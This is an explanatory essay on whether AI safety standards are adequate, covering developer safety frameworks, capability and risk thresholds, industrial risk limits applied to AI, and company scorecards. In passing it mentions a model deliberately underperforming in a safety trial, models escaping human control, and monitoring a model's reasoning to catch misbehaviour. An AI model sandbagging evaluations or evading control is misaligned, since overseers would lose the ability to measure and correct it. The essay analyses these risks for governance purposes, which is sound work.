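# Judging whether AI safety standards are adequate: the indicators and the dispute over the threshold

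## What is being judged when AI safety standards are called adequate?

AI safety standards are the policies, practices and rules meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon or acting outside human control. Most of the debate about them concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The most discussed are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

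Well-informed people disagree about whether AI safety standards are adequate, and part of the disagreement is about what to judge rather than about the facts. One person judges a company's published policy, another judges how the company behaved the last time a release date was close, and a third cares only whether companies and regulators together keep the danger down.

Most of these arguments start from a developer's safety framework, which is its published policy on how it will identify, measure and reduce severe risks from its models.

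### Where safety frameworks came from

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. A month later, shortly before hosting the first AI Safety Summit, the British government released *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a guide to what good company policies might contain. It advised companies to assess a model's risks before building it, set in advance the level of risk they would not accept, tie specific safeguards to that level, reassess the remaining risk, and prepare to pause if the safeguards were not ready. The government presented these practices as a menu of options and said that none was mandatory.

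At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. In the extreme case, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI predicted that the commitments would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Separately,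 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

Four more companies (Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI) joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). By March 2025 twelve developers had published frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study that collected every public version of these documents, still counted twelve in September 2026. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that signed at Seoul under the name Zhipu, may become the thirteenth. Its staff contributed to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which covers openly downloadable models, but their contribution does not mean that the company has adopted the framework.

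### How a framework works

The frameworks differ in detail but share the same logic, which can be illustrated with an invented company, Developer A, and an invented threshold for biological misuse.

1. Name the risk. Developer A describes a path from its model to a catastrophe: a person with a biology degree but no laboratory experience wants to start an epidemic and uses the model as a tutor. The usual term for such a path is a threat model.
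2. Set a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the framework demands stronger safeguards or a halt. Developer A writes that a model crosses the line if novices who use it complete the laboratory steps for a known pathogen at least twice as often as novices who have only a search engine. Call this the novice threshold.
3. Test the model. Developer A recruits two groups of novices, gives one of them the model, and has both work on a harmless stand-in organism. The testers have to draw out everything the model can do, because a half-hearted test makes it look safer than it is. The British guidance also suggested a lower buffer line (one and a half times, say), so that a model does not jump past the real one between two rounds of testing.
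4. Apply the matching safeguard. Suppose the novices with the model succeed two and a half times as often. Developer A must now protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, since a thief who copies them can run it without any restrictions. It must also keep ordinary users from getting the dangerous help, for instance with filters and checks on who holds an account. Then it estimates the risk again with the safeguards in place.
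5. Halt if the safeguard is missing. Developer A may have promised to hold back the release, or to stop developing the model as well. The second promise is the heavier one. It exists because, as the British guidance pointed out, a dangerous model can leak or fall to thieves before anyone releases it.

Real thresholds are vaguer than the invented one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of the twelve published frameworks, quotes Anthropic's threshold as the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and OpenAI's as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. Two honest evaluators could disagree about whether the same trial showed significant help. The British guidance had recommended observations specific enough for different observers to reach the same answer, but it also said the science of testing was too young to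 catch every risk that way. The vagueness therefore comes partly from drafting choices and partly from ignorance, and it is hard to tell from outside how much comes from each.

METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements, and did so again within the year. Each figure is a number of frameworks out of twelve.

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
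| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Drawing out full capability in tests | 7 | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 |
| Updating the policy | 12 | 12 |

The two rarest elements in December were full-strength testing and conditions for halting development. Both matter for something like the novice threshold, because a weak test may fail to show that a model has crossed it, and if development never halts, the threshold restricts only the model's release. The table also records whether an element is present, not how strong it is. METR counted xAI among the nine developers with capability thresholds, although xAI's text describes thresholds that the company "may utilize".

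These counts are also out of date. METR worked from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists five later versions, from 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.4. When Zhu compared successive versions of the frameworks, 75% of the changes he traced weakened or removed a commitment. An AI model did the first round of coding and Zhu checked only about a third of the rows himself, so the exact share may be off, but most of the changes probably did weaken or remove commitments. A count from 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what a company promises today.

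### The document, the conduct and the joint result

A company's written framework is only the first thing one can judge. By reading it, one can check whether Developer A, for example, has a novice threshold, whether that threshold is testable, and whether anything is supposed to happen when a model crosses it.

A developer's conduct is harder to see. Developer A might have an excellent threshold but run its trial with six tired students the week before launch. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, periodically grades AI companies, and reviewers for its *AI Safety Index* (2025) stressed a persistent gap between published frameworks and actual practice. Their examples included a lack of independent oversight, which is a failing of conduct, but also a lack of measurable thresholds, which is a flaw in the document itself. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) described fuller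 frameworks from five leading companies, but with "weak teeth". Some still had no quantitative thresholds, no truly independent audits or no clear statement of who decides.

The judgment can also be about the joint result, meaning what all developers and their regulators achieve together. Suppose Developer A writes an exemplary safety framework and follows it fully. Developer B has an equally capable model, never tests it against anything like the novice threshold, and puts the weights online for anyone to download, which no law prevents. A novice attacker whom Developer A turns away can then get help from Developer B's model, even though Developer A's framework is excellent.

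A December 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six companies that had signed at Seoul or joined later but had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, and found most of them better at setting up institutions than at technical evaluation or verification. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment relied on public information about laws and institutions, so it may make governments look better prepared than they are, as a published framework can for a company.

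### Indicators, thresholds and two kinds of risk

An indicator is something observable that people use as a sign of how safe a developer's conduct is, such as a published test result or an outside audit. The result of Developer A's trial, a figure of two and a half, is an indicator. It means little without a threshold to compare it with, such as the novice threshold, and a threshold is useful only if someone publishes the measurements. One indicator that has drawn much attention is monitorability, or how well people or tools can tell what a model is doing and why from its behaviour and written reasoning. It matters because a model that deliberately underperformed in the trial would pass, and the testers would need some way to notice.

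A developer can assemble its indicators into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. What counts as acceptable depends on risk tolerance, the highest probability and severity of harm that a developer or a society is willing to accept. Risk tolerance is easy to confuse with the capability threshold, but Developer A uses the novice threshold to decide when to add safeguards and risk tolerance to decide when it has added enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes risk management in general as bringing the likelihood and severity of harm down to an acceptable level. Most dangerous industries have a settled level, but frontier AI does not. The March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) says in a footnote that there is no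 consensus on what level of risk is acceptable, nor a clear framework for deciding. Some researchers have proposed numerical limits, but the dispute over whether safety standards are adequate is still largely about what level of risk to accept.

A high grade doesn't always mean that a company's safety standards are adequate, because the grade may be relative. A relative grade compares companies with one another, so if Developer A runs its novice trial and its three rivals run none, Developer A comes top. An absolute grade compares each company with a fixed requirement. If that requirement is an independently checked trial plus safeguards that held up under attack, all four may fail, including Developer A. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used absolute grades, scoring the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from aviation,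 nuclear power and other high-risk industries.

Risk can likewise be residual or marginal. Residual risk is what remains after safeguards. Suppose Developer A's model would create a 1 in 1,000 chance of a successful attack each year without safeguards, and its safeguards stop nine in ten attempts. The residual risk is then about 1 in 10,000 a year. Marginal risk is what one model adds to the risk that exists without it. If Developer B's unguarded model is already online, anyone who gets dangerous help from Developer A's model could have got it from Developer B's, so the marginal risk of Developer A's model is close to zero. If Developer A switched off its safeguards, that marginal risk would stay close to zero, and both companies could correctly say that their own model adds almost no risk. The yearly chance of an attack would still be about 1 in 1,000.

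The judgment therefore depends heavily on the baseline. In the versions METR quoted in December 2025, OpenAI measured assistance to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI. Neither baseline changes when a rival releases a dangerous model. Meta asked whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a natural reading of "uniquely", a model over Meta's threshold could fall back below it if a careless competitor released one that enabled the same scenario.

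### The moderate and the strict standard

Views on how much safety is enough fall roughly into two groups, labelled "moderate" and "strict" here. Most of the writers who hold these views use neither word for themselves.

Under a moderate standard, development may continue as long as the developer tests for severe risks, applies safeguards proportionate to them, discloses what it finds and lets outsiders check. Developer A can therefore continue after crossing the novice threshold if it adds its filters and security, publishes the trial and admits an auditor.

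Under a strict standard, a developer must stop at a set point unless it has shown that the absolute risk is very low. Developer A's filters and auditor help, but they are not enough to meet this standard, and neither is being safer than Developer B. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, takes this position. It argues against any further model development until developers can meet basic criteria, including a guaranteed bound on how badly a system can fail.

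The Seoul commitments fit either family, depending on how much risk a company considers intolerable. The signatories promised to stop if they could not keep residual risk below an intolerable level, but the commitments do not give a number for that level. The standard is moderate at most if a company sets the level at 1 in 100 a year, and strict if it sets the level at 1 in 10 million.

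## How low would the risk have to be?

The Seoul commitments give no figure for an intolerable risk, but regulators of nuclear power, aviation and the chemical industry have published limits on the probability that an activity will kill people. Those limits are the obvious place to start when setting a figure for AI.

### Limits for one person

The simplest limit caps the yearly chance that an activity kills any one individual. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) explains in detail how Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), arrived at its own limit. It sorts risks into three regions. HSE would rule out an activity in the top region whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. It regards risks in the bottom region as insignificant and usually asks for no further action to reduce them. In the tolerable region between these two, people put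 up with a risk because they want what the activity provides, and they expect someone to keep reducing it.

HSE drew the upper line at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It drew the lower line at 1 in a million for both. Risks rarely reach the upper limits. In 1999/2000 mining and quarrying killed about 1 in 14,600 of its workers, and in the late 1990s domestic gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year. The document that set out these limits is old and archived, but HSE said in June 2025 that it was moving the framework to its website and did not intend to change the principles.

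Other industries use similar numbers in different units. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) collected several in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The British nuclear regulator applies the same two figures for the public, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, to each year a plant runs. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. At that limit, a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year would average one such failure a century. Neither industry's limit is simply stricter, because the nuclear figures are for a person's death and the aviation figure is for a machine's failure. A limit for AI would also need a unit, and the choice between one model, one company and the whole industry would make a large difference.

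The one-in-a-million limit is a choice regulators made, not a discovery of safety science. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators have mostly set limits in one of three ways: looking at risks people already accept, such as driving; weighing costs against benefits; or copying another industry. Most seem to have copied, which may be why so many of them use the same number.

### As low as reasonably practicable

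Even when a risk is below the upper limit, in HSE's tolerable region, the operator must keep it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). British employers have a similar duty in general law. According to HSE, the law sets out what they must achieve and mostly lets them decide how.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn guide for inspectors of sites that could have major accidents, reduces the test to two questions for the operator: what more could you do, and why haven't you done it? Cost is an acceptable answer to the second question only if it is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The guide put the value of preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, and mentioned a suggestion that costs could reach ten times the benefit before they became grossly disproportionate. A new valve that would prevent one death every ten years would therefore have a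 benefit of about £165,000 a year. An operator whose risk is near the bottom of the tolerable region could refuse to spend much more than that, while one near the top might have to spend up to £1.65 million a year, and above the region's upper limit cost hardly counts.

Critics call ALARP vague and say it can stifle innovation. It also depends on an industry knowing what good practice is. HSE expects operators to follow established good practice as a minimum, regardless of their risk estimates, but concedes that new or poorly studied hazards may have none. This is a difficulty for frontier AI, where weak filters could come to count as good practice if every leading developer has them.

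The moderate standard resembles ALARP, since both require safeguards in proportion to the risk. But in the British framework, ALARP applies only below a maximum level of risk, so a moderate standard without such a limit includes only part of that framework.

### Limits that tighten as the death toll grows

A limit on individual risk does not reflect whether people die one at a time or all together. A plant that exposes 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk might kill one of them every ten years. Or it might kill nobody for 10,000 years and then everyone in one explosion. The individual risk is the same in both cases, but most people would find the explosion worse.

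Regulators handle this with frequency-number curves, or FN-curves. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. A limit is a downward-sloping line, so bigger accidents have to be rarer.

HSE fixed one point on such a line. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This benchmark comes from a political judgment about one place. After a study of the industrial sites on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, Parliament discussed the risk to people living nearby, and ministers decided that, after improvements, it was just tolerable.

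Extending a limit for one death toll to others requires choosing how fast the tolerable frequency falls as deaths rise. The withdrawn HSE guide assumed inverse proportion, so an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times rarer. A limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths therefore becomes 0.01/N a year for N deaths. The Dutch nuclear regulator is more averse to large accidents. Its limit falls with the square of the death toll, so an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be a hundred times rarer. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the British limit is 1 in 100,000 a year and the Dutch limit is 1 in a billion.

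Regulators have not settled how much extra weight a large accident deserves. The HSE guide says that research had cast doubt on building this extra weight into the formula, and HSE preferred to count expected deaths. Yet HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes advice that judgments about gross disproportion should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency for 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the country and the industry. A proposal that AI should meet "the standard of other industries" therefore has to specify which industry.

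### What these limits would allow for human extinction

Nobody designed these limits for an event that kills everyone, but some people fear that AI could cause one, so it is worth working out what the limits would permit for such an event.

Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's chance of dying that way equals the chance that it happens. An individual limit of one in a million a year therefore permits a one-in-a-million yearly chance of human extinction. With 8 billion people alive, this comes to 8,000 expected deaths a year. HSE's upper limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, would permit roughly a 1% chance of extinction per century.

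The benchmark of 50 deaths gives a very different answer. If the permitted risk falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises, the limit for 8 billion deaths is 0.01 / 8,000,000,000, or 1.25 in a trillion, a year.

| Rule | Yearly limit for 1,000 deaths at once | Yearly limit for 8 billion deaths at once |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's upper limit for each member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
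| HSE's lower line for each person | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| HSE's 50-death benchmark, in inverse proportion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 800 billion |
| Dutch nuclear rule | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 64 billion trillion |

The rows are not quite comparable, because HSE's lower line marks the level below which it stops worrying about a risk, while the 50-death benchmark marks the level at which a risk becomes intolerable. If we compare the two upper limits instead, then for extinction the benchmark is 80 million times stricter than the individual limit.

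There are good reasons to distrust the last column. HSE warned that its benchmark applies directly only to major industrial sites and might not be valid even for a burst dam or a crowd crush in a stadium. Human extinction is much less like an industrial accident than a crowd crush is. The extension also multiplies the death toll by 160 million, so the result depends more on the choice of slope than on anything HSE decided. Switching from the British slope to the Dutch one changes the answer by a factor of about 80 billion. Finally, the benchmark covers a single industrial activity at one site, so it is unclear whether five AI companies would share one allowance or get one each.

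The limit may be too lax, because counting 8 billion deaths leaves out everyone who would have been born later. It may also be too strict, because HSE tolerates risks in return for benefits. HSE points out that electricity kills some people every year and saves many more. If advanced AI cured major diseases, a limit of 1 in 800 billion could lead to far more deaths than it prevented. HSE also said that its criteria were guidelines to use with common sense, and the withdrawn guide described a policy of not enforcing risk reduction where the only concern was the number who might die together. So it wouldn't be reasonable to present 1 in 800 billion as what British regulators would demand of AI. The calculation does show that an individual limit is a weak protection against a shared catastrophe, and that existing rules give no agreed answer.

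Still, the thresholds help show what people disagree about. If an expert puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at 1%, that is about 1 in 1,000 a year when spread evenly, or ten times HSE's upper limit for the public. A less worried expert might say 1 in 10,000 for the decade, or 1 in 100,000 a year. That is below the upper limit, but it is ten times HSE's lower line and 8 million times the extended benchmark. Although their estimates differ a hundredfold, both experts would have to call the risk intolerable under the benchmark, while only the first would have to under the upper individual limit.

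### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose that developers write down their risk tolerance as risk thresholds, alongside their capability thresholds. Risk thresholds are limits on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. They do not propose a figure for these limits.

For the invented Developer A, the novice threshold (the point at which a model doubles novices' success in the laboratory) is a capability threshold. A risk threshold might be that the model must not add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic. To connect the two, Developer A needs to put numbers on its threat model.

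Suppose that 100 people a year would seriously attempt such an attack, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of success without AI. The yearly chance of an attack is then about 1 in 10,000. A model that doubles each person's chance adds another 1 in 10,000, which is exactly what the risk threshold allows, so the novice threshold is in the right place. Now suppose 1,000 people would attempt it. Doubling their chances would add 1 in 1,000, ten times what the risk threshold allows, so Developer A should require stronger safeguards once the model makes novices 10% more likely to succeed. The right capability threshold therefore depends on how many people want to start an epidemic, which no test of the model can measure.

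Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that developers mostly asked whether a model's abilities could lead to large-scale harm and seldom asked how likely that harm was. They point out that this can make thresholds too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

A risk threshold has other advantages. A developer can state the risks of biological and cyber attacks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and avoid spending heavily on the smaller risk. The developer also has to decide what risk is acceptable before it sees the results, which makes it harder to argue afterward that whatever came out is fine. And a regulator can set the limit without prescribing safeguards that might soon be out of date.

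Even so, Koessler and colleagues advise against using risk thresholds to decide directly whether a model goes ahead, mainly because estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, considerably more so than tests of capability. They recommend that a company define risk thresholds, use them to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. American nuclear regulators do something comparable when they use safety goals to judge whether plants in general need new requirements. A risk threshold can also inform a particular decision, for example if the company must notify its board or a regulator when an estimate exceeds it. If risk estimates improve, risk thresholds should carry more weight.

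A risk threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask a different outside assessor about each step of an attack, so that no single assessor determines the overall estimate. They would also prefer regulators to set the thresholds, since most of the people at risk are outside the company. That seems right, though a regulator would have to rely on the same poor estimates.

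### Why marginal risk makes a poor limit

Many developers judge their models by marginal risk, which is sensible because harms such as cyberattacks happened before AI and no developer can answer for all of them. Koessler and colleagues therefore think that a threshold for such risks should usually cover only the increase that AI causes. They add that the increase must be an absolute number, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. For a danger that only AI would create, such as a system that escapes human control, there is no earlier risk to subtract.

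The choice of baseline is the problem. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. The last two baselines change as new models are released. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe starts at 1 in 10,000, and each new release raises it by a tenth of its current level. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after twenty releases the chance is about 1 in 1,500. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic because the total risk can rise across the industry without anyone detecting it.

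Koessler and colleagues raise the related worry that if baselines include the models a company expects from its competitors, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Comparing a new system with existing ones can be a reasonable rule. Under the GAMAB principle (from its French initials) in European transport regulation, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the current state of the art. GAMAB allows no increase in risk, so the total cannot grow as it can under a marginal-risk test. It also works best where people have already accepted the existing system, and nobody has made that decision about a rival's AI model. Marginal risk is useful for working out how much risk each developer added, but as a test of acceptability it needs a fixed baseline and a cap on the total.

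### What a usable limit for AI still lacks

Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' acceptance criteria lack a clear link to harm as well as a fixed baseline. When a threshold specifies only a capability, it is hard to judge how strong the matching safeguard must be, because nobody has said which accident it should prevent or how often. Capability thresholds also fit some harms badly, because a model can violate people's rights, for instance by discriminating against them, without being especially capable.

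AI safety standards also lack a way to add risks together. American regulators once limited three dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic release and blast) separately, each to 30 in a million. They replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, about the same as the three limits added together. AI developers mostly judge each risk separately and don't say how the results combine. If a model carries five independent risks, each just under a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, it meets every limit, but the chance of at least one disaster in any year is about 1 in 2,000. Risks are even harder to add when one harm is measured in deaths and another is a loss of trust. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

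Developers also often leave out a safety margin, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for one. The margin allows for the chance that a test misses part of what a model can do, or that users find a way around the safeguards. If Developer A's trial could be wrong by a factor of three, a result just under the novice threshold is not reassuring.

### Can anyone estimate such probabilities?

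Many people would reject this exercise because they think nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and they have a strong case. There are few past incidents to count, researchers understand poorly why AI systems fail, and the worst outcomes may come from something nobody has thought of. Koessler and colleagues accept all of this and add that companies know what their models can do while governments know more about potential attackers, so neither has all the relevant information. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a number can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. A developer's claim to have shown a risk below 1.25 in a trillion would not be credible.

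The usual reply is that a developer accepts some level of risk every time it releases a model, whether or not it writes that level down. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies already make these judgments implicitly, and that the difficulty of agreeing on a tolerance is a reason to start early. A developer that refuses to name a figure still has a tolerance, but outsiders can't see it, dispute it or notice when it changes.

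I find this reply convincing about tolerance but less so about estimates. People can say what risk they would accept without being able to measure the risk they face, and a stated tolerance can be useful even when the estimates are terrible. Suppose experts place the yearly risk from a model anywhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. If the tolerance is 1 in 10 million, the model fails on every estimate, so nobody needs to find out who is right. But if the tolerance is 1 in 10,000, the model passes on some estimates and fails on others, and someone has to decide whether doubt counts for or against the developer.

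Before the Paris summit of February 2025, *AI risk thresholds*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, made the more practical argument that governments should adopt imperfect interim limits instead of waiting for certainty. It noted that regulators in radiology and food safety have relied on expert consensus where data were scarce. However, the limits it suggested were abilities such as self-replication, combined with a ceiling on the computing power used in training. Koessler and colleagues would call these capability and compute thresholds. They might well be useful, but they leave open how much risk is acceptable.

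HSE says it rarely bans something without relying on a numerical limit, and does so only when it cannot find a control measure that "one could feel confident would work in practice". Its example is 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that Britain banned in 1967 because exposure was so hard to control. Someone who holds a strict standard could argue that a sufficiently capable AI system belongs in the same category, because nobody can show that its risk is low if the risk can't be estimated. A defender of a moderate standard would answer that Britain had good evidence of 2-naphthylamine's harm before banning it, and that ignorance about a technology's risk is not comparable evidence.

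## How do independent scorecards grade the companies?

Since nobody can yet reliably estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, several organisations grade the companies on things outsiders can observe, such as published policies, test reports and protections for whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute considers many kinds of evidence in its AI Safety Index. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded only the written safety frameworks, on behalf of SaferAI, a French risk-management non-profit. Anthropic scored highest in both, with a C+ in the Index and 34% in SaferAI's study. How bad these marks are depends on what the graders looked at and how they combined it.

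### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute published the first edition of the Index in late 2024 and the fourth, called Summer 2026, in July 2026. The latest edition covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI; the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek; and Mistral, a French developer that is new to the Index. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, which fall into six domains:

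- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers the tests a company ran on its main models and whether outsiders took part.
- Current harms (9) covers safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4) covers the written policy.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
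- Information sharing (10) covers openness about models and incidents, voluntary commitments and lobbying.

Most of the evidence came from public documents and news reports. In April 2026, the institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades don't cover anything that happened later.

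Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each only on domains in their own field. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could treat the lack of an outside audit as decisive while another gave more credit for thorough internal tests. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts 0.3. The institute asked reviewers to grade on an absolute scale rather than rank the companies, so in principle all nine could have earned an A.

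### The grades in Summer 2026

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
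| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The Future of Life Institute appears to round scores down to the nearest letter grade. OpenAI's 2.28 is therefore a C, because a C+ starts at 2.3, though one passage of the report gives OpenAI a C+. OpenAI scored 2.31 in December 2025, so a drop of 0.03 lowered its grade from C+ to C.

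Rounding down would also explain why Anthropic's overall score is higher than the average of its letter grades. Its six grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55. The published score is 2.66 because the institute averaged the domain scores before converting them to letters.

Averaging the domains equally is a judgment about what matters. It gives existential safety, which covers a company's plan for keeping control of very capable AI, the same weight as openness about lobbying and system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model). People who agree on the evidence can reach different overall grades by weighting existential safety differently. Without it, Anthropic's other five grades average 2.80, a B-. When it counts for a sixth of the total, as it does now, the average is 2.55, a C+. The grade falls to a C once existential safety counts for more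 than a third, and at half the total the average is 2.05. Someone who thinks that no amount of transparency can make up for a missing control plan would give Anthropic a D+ overall, its grade for existential safety.

The order of the leading companies is much more robust. In every domain, Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is better than Meta's, so no weighting of these grades would reverse the order. Before rounding, however, OpenAI leads in risk assessment, so it could rank first if that domain dominated the total. The Index is therefore better evidence of which company is ahead than of whether the leader is good enough.

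Anthropic's top score has hardly changed in a year. It was 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), 2.67 in December and 2.66 in 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind improved between the first two of these editions and then slipped slightly, while xAI fell from 1.23 to 0.65 over the year. Small changes mean little, since the latest edition has two new indicators (on serious incidents and military use) and one new reviewer. AI models also became far more capable over that year, so precautions adequate for the old models might be inadequate for the new ones. The grades alone don't show whether Anthropic's precautions kept pace with its models, or stayed the same while the reviewers did not raise their standards.

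### What the reviewers found behind the letters

The reviewers' reasons are often more useful than the letter grades. Under risk assessment, the Future of Life Institute reports that no company had run a human uplift trial, the experiment that the invented Developer A ran with two groups of novices, on the main models in this edition. So nobody had directly measured how much these models help a novice, which is what several companies' thresholds are about. A company can still learn something from automated tests or from having experts question the model.

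Almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid outside testers, and other companies disclosed little about whether their testers were free to publish. Testing also tended to come late. Only OpenAI explained how outside tests relate to its staff's use of a model, and it said some tests finished only after a period of broad internal use. If a model can cause harm while still inside the company, by escaping control or being stolen, the danger begins before such tests are finished.

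Existential safety was the weakest domain. The highest grade in the table is a D+, although the institute's summary gives it as a C-. Reviewers found no explicit safety strategy at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but graded those three above the rest for their research and their support for outside researchers. The other six companies all got an F.

Some reviewers also doubted the main lines of research. Companies hope to catch a misbehaving model by studying its internal workings or reading its written reasoning, but one reviewer objected that "detection is not prevention". This is a good objection to a plan that stops at detection, but a weaker one if the company has decided in advance how it will respond, for instance by shutting the model down. The important question then is whether the company would really do so.

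The gap between policy and conduct was clearer in governance. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Meta described a reasonable whistleblowing policy in the survey, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from disparaging it.

### How SaferAI graded the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues took a narrower approach, scoring twelve written frameworks against their 65 criteria from other high-risk industries. Scores on each criterion could range from 0%, if the framework did not mention the matter, to 100%, if its treatment was exemplary. Firm promises such as "we will" scored higher than vague ones such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

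The criteria fall under four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them (with safeguards and security), and governing the whole process. Within each dimension, the researchers weighted each criterion by how important they thought it was.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8%. Anthropic's narrow lead depends on how the dimensions are weighted, because it comes from governance, Anthropic's best dimension, where it scored 49% and OpenAI scored 35%. Across the other three dimensions, OpenAI averaged about 33% and Anthropic about 29%.

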